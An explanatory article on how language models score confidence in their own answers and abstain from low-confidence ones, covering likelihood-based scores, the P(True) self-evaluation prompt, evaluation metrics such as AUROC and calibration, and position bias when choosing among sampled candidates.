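# Self-evaluation and selective generation in language models

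## Confidence scores and the option to abstain

In research on large language models, self-evaluation means having a model judge an answer it has just produced. The judgement is usually a number. The system can release the answer if the number reaches a cut-off, and otherwise reply "I don't know" or hand the question to a person. Releasing only some answers in this way is called selective generation, and giving no answer is called abstention.

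The option to abstain matters because a language model will produce some text in reply to almost any question, and its wrong answers (called hallucinations) read as smoothly as its right ones. A system that could tell them apart, even roughly, could make fewer errors by withholding some answers. To do this, it needs a confidence score, which is a number attached to one answer that is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from uncertainty about a question, which is how widely the model's possible answers to that question vary. In practice, people often use uncertainty as a stand-in for confidence.

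Self-evaluation is one of several sources of confidence scores. The one that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigned to its own text while generating it. Much of the case for self-evaluation is based on problems with using that probability as a confidence score.

### The probability of a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

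Since every step yields a probability, the whole answer has one too. Write $x$ for the question and $y = y^1 y^2 \dots y^l$ for an answer of $l$ tokens. The probability of the answer is the product of the $l$ token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. In the notation of Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, the sequence likelihood is

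$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x)$$

and the length-normalized version divides by the number of tokens:

$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x)$$

Exponentiating the sum of the token log-probabilities gives the product of the token probabilities, and exponentiating the mean gives their geometric mean. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the reciprocal of the geometric mean and so ranks answers in the reverse order.

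Neither formula has a term for truth. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model as an estimate of how often each sequence of words occurs among the passages of a language, and concludes that a high probability means a text is typical, not that it is correct. Typical answers are often correct, which is why likelihood is of some use as a confidence score. But two features of the formula make likelihood a less reliable measure of correctness, even when the model has learned the answer.

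### Length and wording

The first problem with using the product of token probabilities as a confidence score is that it shrinks as the answer gets longer, because each probability is below one. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and forty give about 0.015, although the model was equally sure at each step. A system that thresholds on the product will therefore withhold long answers because of their length.

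Dividing the log-likelihood by output length overcorrects for length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples from each of several datasets in translation, summarization and grade-school mathematics, and fitted a straight line to each score against output length. Uncertainty computed from the plain likelihood rose with length, while uncertainty computed from perplexity, which includes the division, fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives a doubtful date a probability of 0.10 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.31 in a two-token answer but 0.88 in a twenty-token sentence, because the nineteen easy tokens outweigh the one that carries the fact.

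But some of the length effect reflects differences in quality. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to the mathematics problems were less accurate, presumably because harder problems take more steps. In translation, quality hardly varied with length, so a score that changes with length is misleading. To correct the scores, they fit a line that predicts the score from the length and subtract that prediction. For mathematics and summarization, they then add back the part of the trend that matches how quality changes with length, which requires some examples of known quality. They report consistent improvements on models with eight or nine billion parameters.

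Differences in wording are a harder problem, and dividing by length does not correct for them. A model assigns probability to strings, and many strings can express the same fact, so they share the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its name. One of its multiple-choice questions asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. In another example, GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020) had to choose the most populous country in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was replaced by "U.S. of A."

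*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) turns the idea into a quantity. For each listed answer $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings with the same meaning. The amount of competition is then

$$\sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

or, in words, the probability that went to the right concepts in the wrong spelling. The same work gives a useful limit: if the probability lying outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed the choice.

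When a model writes a free-form answer instead of choosing from a list, it can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer, which makes confidence scores misleading when compared between questions. Suppose a model assigns 0.5 to "United States", 0.3 to "USA" and 0.1 to "the U.S.". It is 90% sure of the country, but its best answer scores only 0.5. If the answer were a year with only one natural way to write it, the same confidence would give a score of 0.9. The problem is much worse for full sentences than for single names because, as *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) points out, two sentences can share a meaning while differing in both words and grammar.

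Holtzman and colleagues proposed correcting multiple-choice scores by dividing the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "the answer is:". This keeps an answer from scoring low just because its wording is rare. On the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length normalization reached 77.2%. No single correction was best on every benchmark, even for the models of that time.

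How well likelihood works as a confidence score depends on the questions. Ren and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that play on popular misconceptions. This is an especially hard test for likelihood because the typical answer is often false. They measured how often a correct answer outscored a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. Sequence likelihood reached 39.8% with Google's PaLM 2 Large and 40.5% with GPT-3, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Length normalization raised the figures to 50.1% and 42.1%. Both models date from 2023 or earlier. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports more favorable results. When the dataset, model and sampling method are all held fixed, answers with a higher probability are often more likely to be correct. Among several answers to the same question, however, likelihood is useful only if the model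 is already fairly accurate on the task, and it is not a reliable guide to which sampling method or setting to use.

### A score and a threshold

Letting a machine decline to answer is an old idea. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace today's methods to Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

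Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the reject option to deep networks. They argued that few people can say how much worse an error is than a refusal, for example when a car's autopilot can hand control back to the driver. They instead let the user set a tolerable error rate and aimed to answer as many inputs as possible within it. Their system pairs a classifier with a second function that outputs 1 for "answer" and 0 for "don't know". On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the system answered for almost 60% of the images. They could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the true label would be missing from the network's five best guesses for at most 2% of the images it answered.

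The same rule applies to a language model. Let $s(x, \hat{y})$ be the confidence score of the answer $\hat{y}$ to the question $x$, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. The system releases $\hat{y}$ if $s(x, \hat{y}) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of the released answers that are wrong.

The example table lists a system's answers to ten questions, one per question, from the highest score to the lowest. The last two columns give the coverage and the risk when the threshold equals that row's score, so the system releases that answer and all those above it.

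| Score | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 0.90 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.70 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 0.60 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.40 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

With no abstention, the risk is 40%. A threshold of 0.40 drops two answers, both wrong, and lowers the risk to 25% at 80% coverage. A threshold of 0.70 drops three more answers, two of them correct, and keeps a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80, so the risk falls only to 20% while coverage falls to 50%. The higher threshold is a poor choice, because the user could have had a lower risk of 17% at 60% coverage.

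Plotting the table's last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve generally rises to the right, though the table shows that it need not rise at every step. With ten answers, the area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, here 0.19. If the score had put all six correct answers first, the AURC would be 0.11. A random order gives 0.40 on average, the same as the error rate. AURC therefore depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well the score sorts them, so a more accurate model can have a better AURC even with a worse confidence score.

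Comparing systems that abstain at different rates requires care. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Per question asked, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more correct ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5%, and even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones. A fair comparison measures the models' risk at the same coverage.

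### Ranking

AUROC measures the sorting alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 beat all four wrong ones, which makes twelve wins. Those at 0.70 and 0.60 lose to the error at 0.80 and beat the other three, for six more, and the one at 0.40 beats two. That is 20 wins out of 24, an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5. (Ren and colleagues call this measure "calibration-AUC", a slightly unfortunate name, since it has to do with ranking and not with calibration.)

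AUROC is only as reliable as the "correct" and "wrong" labels behind it, and on large benchmarks a program usually assigns them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random labelling errors add noise to AUROC without favouring any method, but errors that correlate with the confidence score bias it, and more data does not remove the bias. For example, ROUGE-L, a popular measure that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, favours short answers, and so does sequence likelihood. Sequence likelihood therefore gets a higher AUROC than it should when ROUGE-L determines the labels.

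Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on four datasets and four models, with seven ways of grading the answers. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. As a control, they used answer length alone as a confidence score. It was competitive under several word-overlap and embedding graders but came last when another language model did the grading. The language-model graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. This is a reason to distrust older results in which likelihood does well under ROUGE. Santilli and colleagues also raise a concern that applies particularly to self-evaluation. If the same model grades the answers and provides the confidence scores, the grades and scores may share errors, which would make the measured AUROC too high.

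### Calibration

A score can sort answers well and still be a bad probability. Calibration asks for more than order: of the answers that score 0.70, about 70% should be correct. To measure calibration error, one groups answers with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, counting each group by its size. Split the ten answers into the top five and the bottom five. The top five average 0.84 and four of them are correct, a gap of 0.04. The bottom five average 0.40 and two of them are correct, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.02. (Ten answers are far too few for a real estimate, and another grouping would give another figure.)

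The Brier score measures calibration without grouping answers. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.17, and the single error at 0.80 accounts for more than a third of that.

Halving every score, to a range of 0.10 to 0.475, preserves their order, so the AUROC of 0.83, the risk-coverage curve and the AURC don't change. Calibration gets much worse, because the top five scores now average 0.42 though four of the five answers are correct. The calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.29, and the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.27. Selective generation works as well as before if the threshold is also halved, from 0.70 to 0.35. If the threshold stayed at 0.70, the system would abstain on every question.

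Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but fail to rank answers. If all ten answers get a score of 0.60 and 60% of them are correct, calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require only that a confidence score rank answers coherently, whether or not its values are probabilities.

Calibration still matters for abstaining. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged because the answers stay in the same order, but halving only the two highest scores, as might happen if those two answers came from an unfamiliar subject, lowers it from 0.83 to 0.67. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) describe a real case of uneven distortion in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even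 mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from a different dataset. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half, so it gave wrong answers there while abstaining on familiar questions it would have answered correctly.

The system could answer 48% of the questions with 80% of its answers correct when it used the model's top probability as the confidence score. Kamath and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier to predict errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included some unfamiliar questions from a third dataset. The classifier raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy. A perfect selector would have reached 75% with the same answers, so most of the possible improvement remained.

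### One token in place of many

That model picked its answer from a fixed passage, so its probabilities covered a closed set of candidates. A language model that writes freely has no such set, and the probability of its answer is a less reliable measure of confidence because it also depends on the answer's length and wording. Self-evaluation turns the open question back into a closed one. Once the model has answered, the system gives it a second prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct, with "yes" and "no" as the options. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The best-known score of this kind is P(True).

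The score now comes from a single prediction step, however long the answer is, so it doesn't shrink with length as a product of many token probabilities does. The two options are fixed in advance, so little probability is split among synonyms. Ren and colleagues also had an empirical reason for this approach. Earlier work had found that language models are well calibrated when they answer multiple-choice questions or mark statements as true or false, and much less so on open-ended text. The method requires at least one more run of the model per answer.

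When a model evaluates its own answer, it still gives a probability of text, in this case the text of a verdict. "Yes" can be a typical continuation of a plausible false answer, just as the false answer was a typical continuation of the question. The method doesn't rule this out, so only experiments can show how closely the verdict matches the truth.

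## Asking the model whether its answer is true

The score P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. Once the model has answered, the second prompt looks in outline like this:

```
Question: [the question]
Proposed Answer: [the model's answer]
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
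```

The prompt ends where one of the two labels should come next. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token, divided by the total probability it assigns to the two labels.

Both options are visible in the prompt before the model has to choose, and a single letter stands for each. Kadavath and colleagues had found that this layout gives good calibration on multiple-choice questions. They then showed their models answers written by people, half of them right and half wrong, and asked for a verdict on each. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. (An option reading "none of the above" worked much less well.)

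This prompt doesn't indicate who wrote the proposed answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from someone else's. Versions for chat models can show who wrote it. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) keeps the original conversation, where the answer appears as the model's own reply, and adds a user message asking whether the model believes the answer above is correct. The model may reply only "Yes" or "No".

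Continuing the same text also saves compute, because the software can reuse its work on the question and the answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, report that the self-evaluation adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token. That is very little compared with an answer of several hundred tokens.

### From token probabilities to a score

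"True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front can all be separate tokens in a model's vocabulary, so a program that looks up only one of them will miss some of the probability. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the common spellings of each label first. For every token $v$ the model computes a number $\ell_v$, called a logit, and the probability of the token is $\exp(\ell_v)$ divided by the sum of such terms over the whole vocabulary. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of spellings of "True" and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of spellings of "False", then

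$$\ell_{\text{True}} = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} \exp(\ell_v), \qquad \ell_{\text{False}} = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} \exp(\ell_v)$$

and the score is

$$s = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so $s$ is the probability of all spellings of "True" divided by the probability of all spellings of both labels. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a difference of 1.1, or odds of about three to one, gives 0.75.

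Suppose the three spellings of "True" get probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, "False" gets 0.20 in a single spelling, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. The score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Counting only the most common spelling of each label would give 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Competing wordings split the probability here too, but there are few enough of them to list.

Dividing by the total for both labels hides how small that total is. If "True" gets 0.003, "False" gets 0.001, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to words that would begin an explanation, the score is still 0.75, although the model was unlikely to give either label. The total is therefore worth checking as well as the ratio. Phalod's program switches to the labels 1 and 0 if it finds no usable token for "True" or "False".

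### The first experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All four had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chat assistants. The models answered questions from five sources: trivia (TriviaQA), passages with the last word missing (Lambada), arithmetic, grade-school mathematics problems with written solutions (GSM8k), and short Python programs (HumanEval).

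Kadavath and colleagues compared several prompts. Their "zero-shot" prompt puts a fixed text with six worked examples, each with its verdict, before the question, so it is not quite zero-shot. They say it was the first prompt they tried and that they did not optimize it. Their 20-shot prompt instead uses twenty examples drawn at random from the same test set.

With the fixed prompt and a single proposed answer, P(True) visibly separated the 52-billion-parameter model's right answers from its wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost all of them were above 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong. A system that released every arithmetic answer scoring above 50% would have withheld almost none. It could still have used the ranking by setting a higher threshold, chosen on graded answers.

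Giving the model more examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This would be expected if the examples mostly show how often answers to such questions are right, rather than how to recognize a wrong one. Because the twenty examples came from the test set, the good calibration of the 20-shot prompt depends on having graded answers to the same kind of question that users will ask.

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The growing difference is weak evidence for that, because it also depends on how many answers are right to begin with. For example, a judge that always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would raise the share of right answers from 5% overall to 17%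 among those it accepts, a gain of 12 percentage points. If half the answers were right, the same judge would raise the share to 80%, a gain of 30 points.

The Brier scores need similar care. The smaller models failed nearly every programming and mathematics problem, so they could get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives zero has a Brier score of 0.02, while one that always gives 0.5 has a score of 0.25. Kadavath and colleagues make the same point about their own charts.

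### Showing the model its other samples

Another variant samples five answers to the question and lists them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas" before asking whether one of them is true. This improved results considerably on trivia, missing words and arithmetic, where answers are short. It helped less on programs and written solutions.

The six examples in the fixed prompt suggest why. The proposed answer occurs three times among the five ideas in each of the three examples marked true, and only once in each of the three marked false. In one of the false examples, the question is who was the third president of the United States and the proposed answer is James Monroe, but three of the five ideas name Jefferson. In another, the question is 33 times 849 and the five ideas are all different products. A model could imitate these verdicts by counting repeats, without any knowledge of presidents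 or multiplication. P(True) in this variant therefore probably partly measures agreement among samples, which is itself a confidence score.

Counting matching answers is of little use for long answers, since two correct programs rarely match word for word. In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues observed that their larger models often wrote several different correct programs for one problem, so variety there did not mean that the model didn't know the answer. For programs and mathematics solutions, the answers scored above 0.5 seemed to be more accurate with the fixed prompt than with the 20-shot prompt. However, combining twenty examples with five samples gave the best Brier score on every task. That variant takes much more computation, because the model has to write five answers to grade one.

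### Why its own mistakes are hard to spot

Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge.

They suggest two reasons why a model would find its own answers hard to judge. The answers may lie close to the border between what it would accept and what it would reject, or the model may be overconfident about them. If training has left Monroe nearly as plausible to a model as Jefferson for the third president, it will sometimes answer "Monroe" and then judge that answer with the same parameters that made the mistake possible. A much weaker model might answer "Barack Obama", which the stronger model can reject easily.

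But the pattern held for judges of all sizes. Even for the smallest model, the largest model's answers were harder to judge than its own. So at least part of the difficulty comes from the answers rather than from self-evaluation. A better model makes fewer crude mistakes, and those that remain are harder for any judge to detect. If so, using a different model of the same ability as the judge would remove only some of the problem.

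### Tests on later models

Chat models receive further training that can change these probabilities, so the 2022 results may not hold for them. The table shows the AUROC of P(True) that *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports for answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model family OpenAI released in 2025. CS_QA contains commonsense questions, NQ contains questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen for their difficulty.

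| Model | CS_QA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.697 | 0.703 | 0.837 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.626 | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.644 |

All of these are better than chance, but P(True) is a good score for science questions and a weak one for obscure facts. A larger model has a clear advantage on two of the four datasets and none on the other two. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are better judges, because each larger model here also had harder mistakes to judge.

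Questions about tables gave worse results. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) had five models answer 836 questions from the TableBench benchmark and then, in a second turn, judge whether their answers were correct. The models got only 27% to 37% of the questions right. The AUROC was 0.77 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.62 for both Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. Yet Gemini had by far the lowest calibration error (0.18, against 0.50 or more for the others), so choosing a model by calibration alone would have selected the one whose scores were worse than chance for deciding when to abstain.

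Phalod ran the test on multiple-choice questions with small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, P(True) from Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.667 for the same model and 0.363 for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The TruthfulQA results seem to justify the worry that "true" might be just another typical continuation.

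The wording of the second prompt also mattered. When Phalod reworded the question as an audit of the answer, the AUROC of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, with the answers unchanged. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that P(True) was more stable within a conversation. It ranked correct answers well at both turns and hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. It changed mainly when a rival answer contradicted the model's.

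No single figure describes how well P(True) works, because results depend heavily on the set-up. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. How well the methods worked depended on the task and on whether the model answered directly or reasoned first. All of these papers used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can indicate where the method is weak but don't measure how well it works on today's best systems.

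### Reasoning before the verdict

P(True) makes the model judge a sum or a proof in a single prediction step, without writing down any intermediate results. Models that write out long reasoning before they reply could in principle do better. One model in Phalod's test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, was trained on the output of such a reasoning model, and its P(True) did worse than length-normalized likelihood on both datasets. But Phalod read the verdict from the next token, so the model had no chance to reason first.

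The best evidence that reasoning helps concerns confidence that a model writes out as a percentage. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before stating its answer and its confidence. Without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56 and accuracy was 41%. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, they rose to 0.80 and 63%. Solving more problems doesn't fully explain the higher AUROC, because on questions of plain fact, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised it from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed (51% against 53%).

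Podolak and Verma's explanation is that rival answers appear in the model's reasoning, and that its stated confidence reflects how many there were. To test this, they gave the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the final answer. The spread of its predictions detected wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.841 against 0.851 with the longest reasoning). So the useful information was in the reasoning text, available to any reader. They go on to claim that the model has no other access to its own uncertainty. The experiment doesn't prove this, but it gives no sign that the model needed any other access.

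*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are consistently better calibrated than their counterparts without reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds the same for problems that need reasoning, but the advantage is less consistent for factual questions. On those questions, small models fine-tuned on other models' reasoning were often worse calibrated than ordinary chat models.

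Reasoning can also make a verdict worse. In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), models that reasoned before answering gave a higher probability to the option they chose, and the increase was largest when that option was wrong. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged answers with the reasoning behind them either visible or hidden. Visible reasoning changed the verdicts and could mislead the judge, whether or not the judge had written it.

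In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) come closest to testing the effect of reasoning before the verdict, although their judges graded answers by other models. They had the judge give scores from 1 to 9 and took the average, weighted by the probability of each score. Having the judge write a brief explanation before the score lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, leaving the explanation out raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.7% to 79.3%. When a small model had to name the better of two answers without scoring them, it usually did better with the explanation.

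They attribute the loss to sharpening. Once the model has written an explanation that ends in a conclusion, the conclusion all but fixes the next token. For P(True), one can write the effect as a sum over every explanation $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(\text{True} \mid x, \hat{y}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x, \hat{y}) \, P(\text{True} \mid r, x, \hat{y})$$

Suppose the model would write an explanation supporting the answer 70% of the time, and then give "True" a probability of 0.98. The other 30% of the time, it would write an explanation against the answer, and then give "True" a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of "True", averaged over explanations, is 0.69. A system that samples a single explanation gets either 0.98 or 0.02, and neither reflects this uncertainty. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting probabilities would recover it, but would take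 several times as much computation.

This may reconcile the two sets of results. Reasoning helps when it brings up alternatives and the final score accounts for them, but it does harm when the model commits to one line of argument and bases its confidence only on the last sentence. The meaning of the confidence score also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the problem, which is close to P(IK), while confidence afterwards is about the particular answer it reached.

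### When the provider hides the probabilities

P(True) requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels "True" and "False", which a company offering a model through an API may not provide. Without them, the user sees only the label the model writes. Scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both appear as "True", so the user can't set a stricter threshold for accepting answers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using a model's written rating instead of its token probabilities. They had nine open chat models, from 2 to 123 billion parameters, generate many solutions to each of a set of mathematics and reasoning problems and rate each solution 0 or 1. They then compared the ratings of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probability of the token "1" favored the right solution in 62.3% of pairs, and the written digit alone did so in 52.2%, where chance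 is 50%.

The ratings also served as weights in a vote among the solutions, and the token probability was a much more useful weight than the written digit. Ten solutions weighted by the token probability did as well as 18.6 in an unweighted vote, while ten weighted by the written digit did only as well as 11.1.

A user can estimate the model's probability of "True" by asking for the verdict many times, with random sampling switched on, and counting how often it is "True". If the underlying probability is 0.75, ten verdicts estimate it with a standard error of 0.14, and a hundred with one of 0.04. Even a hundred verdicts will rarely distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, which matters if most scores are near the top. A reasoning model also generates a new explanation each time, so the fraction of "True" verdicts estimates the whole sum in the formula above. Asking the model for a number instead takes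 less computation.

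## Choosing among several candidate answers before grading one

P(True) grades a single answer, and if that answer is wrong, the system can only withhold it. But a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on another try, so Ren and colleagues at Google sampled several answers to each question and had the model pick one, then grade it.

The system asks the model the same question several times with random sampling and removes duplicate answers. (Asking for several different answers in one reply produced worse answers.) The model can then judge the candidates in two ways.

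Sample and Select lists the candidates as options A, B, C and so on in a multiple-choice question and prompts the model for the letter of the best one. It selects the candidate whose letter gets the highest probability and uses that probability as the confidence score.

Sample and Eval applies P(True) to each candidate separately, with "Yes" and "No" as the labels. The system selects the candidate with the highest probability of "Yes" and uses that probability as the score. In a variant, the prompt also lists the other candidates.

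A system that abstains has to compare candidate answers to the same question to choose one, and compare scores across questions to decide when to abstain. If the candidates are listed with letters, the probability the model gives each letter is useful for choosing among them, because the model sees them side by side, but it is a poor score for comparing questions, because it depends on what else is on the list. Ren and colleagues found three faults in this letter-based scoring.

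### Position bias

A candidate's score can change when the same candidates appear in a different order. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured the effect on 20 models. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, was 53.1%. It rose to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to option A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

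The bias could come from an option's position in the list or from its letter. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and in another test removed them. They measured the bias by how much the model's success rate varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so its bias came mostly from the letters. Llama 30B still had a marked position bias without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the options fairly did not help, and having it reason first helped only a little.

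Ren and colleagues shuffle the candidates, ask the model again, and average each candidate's probability over the orders. Suppose candidate X gets 0.70 as option A and Y gets 0.30 as option B. After a swap, Y gets 0.55 as option A and X gets 0.45 as option B. The averages are 0.575 for X and 0.425 for Y, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put each candidate in each position once.

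Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper correction. They assume that the observed probability is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{candidate})$$

In the example, the two orders together imply that the model favors the letter A by about 1.7 to 1, whichever answer it labels. Dividing by that factor gives X a probability of 0.58. The system estimates the preference by reordering the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and then corrects the rest without further runs.

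Position bias can be invisible in a benchmark average. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge about teaching, reports that some models avoided option D. Their overall scores were still very close to the average over all four positions, because the correct answers were spread almost evenly over the letters. This even spread doesn't help selective generation, which needs a reliable score for each question.

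### Several right answers

A multiple-choice exam question usually has one right option, but when the options are sampled answers, several can be right. If four candidates give the right answer in different words and the model splits its probability evenly among them, each option's letter gets only 0.25. The score is then low even on a question the model can answer well. Deleting duplicates doesn't solve this, because it removes only answers with identical text.

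The split is often far from even, which makes the score even harder to interpret. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", commercial systems that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Each list contained five identical copies of one correct choice, so each copy should have received 0.20. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Liquid AI's d1, the average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 37 to 79 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and 76% to 98% of their answers picked the first copy. The gap for TypeSafe AI's Jev was 17 to 26 points. In one list, Luna gave 0.82 to the first copy and between 0.02 and 0.09 to each of the others.

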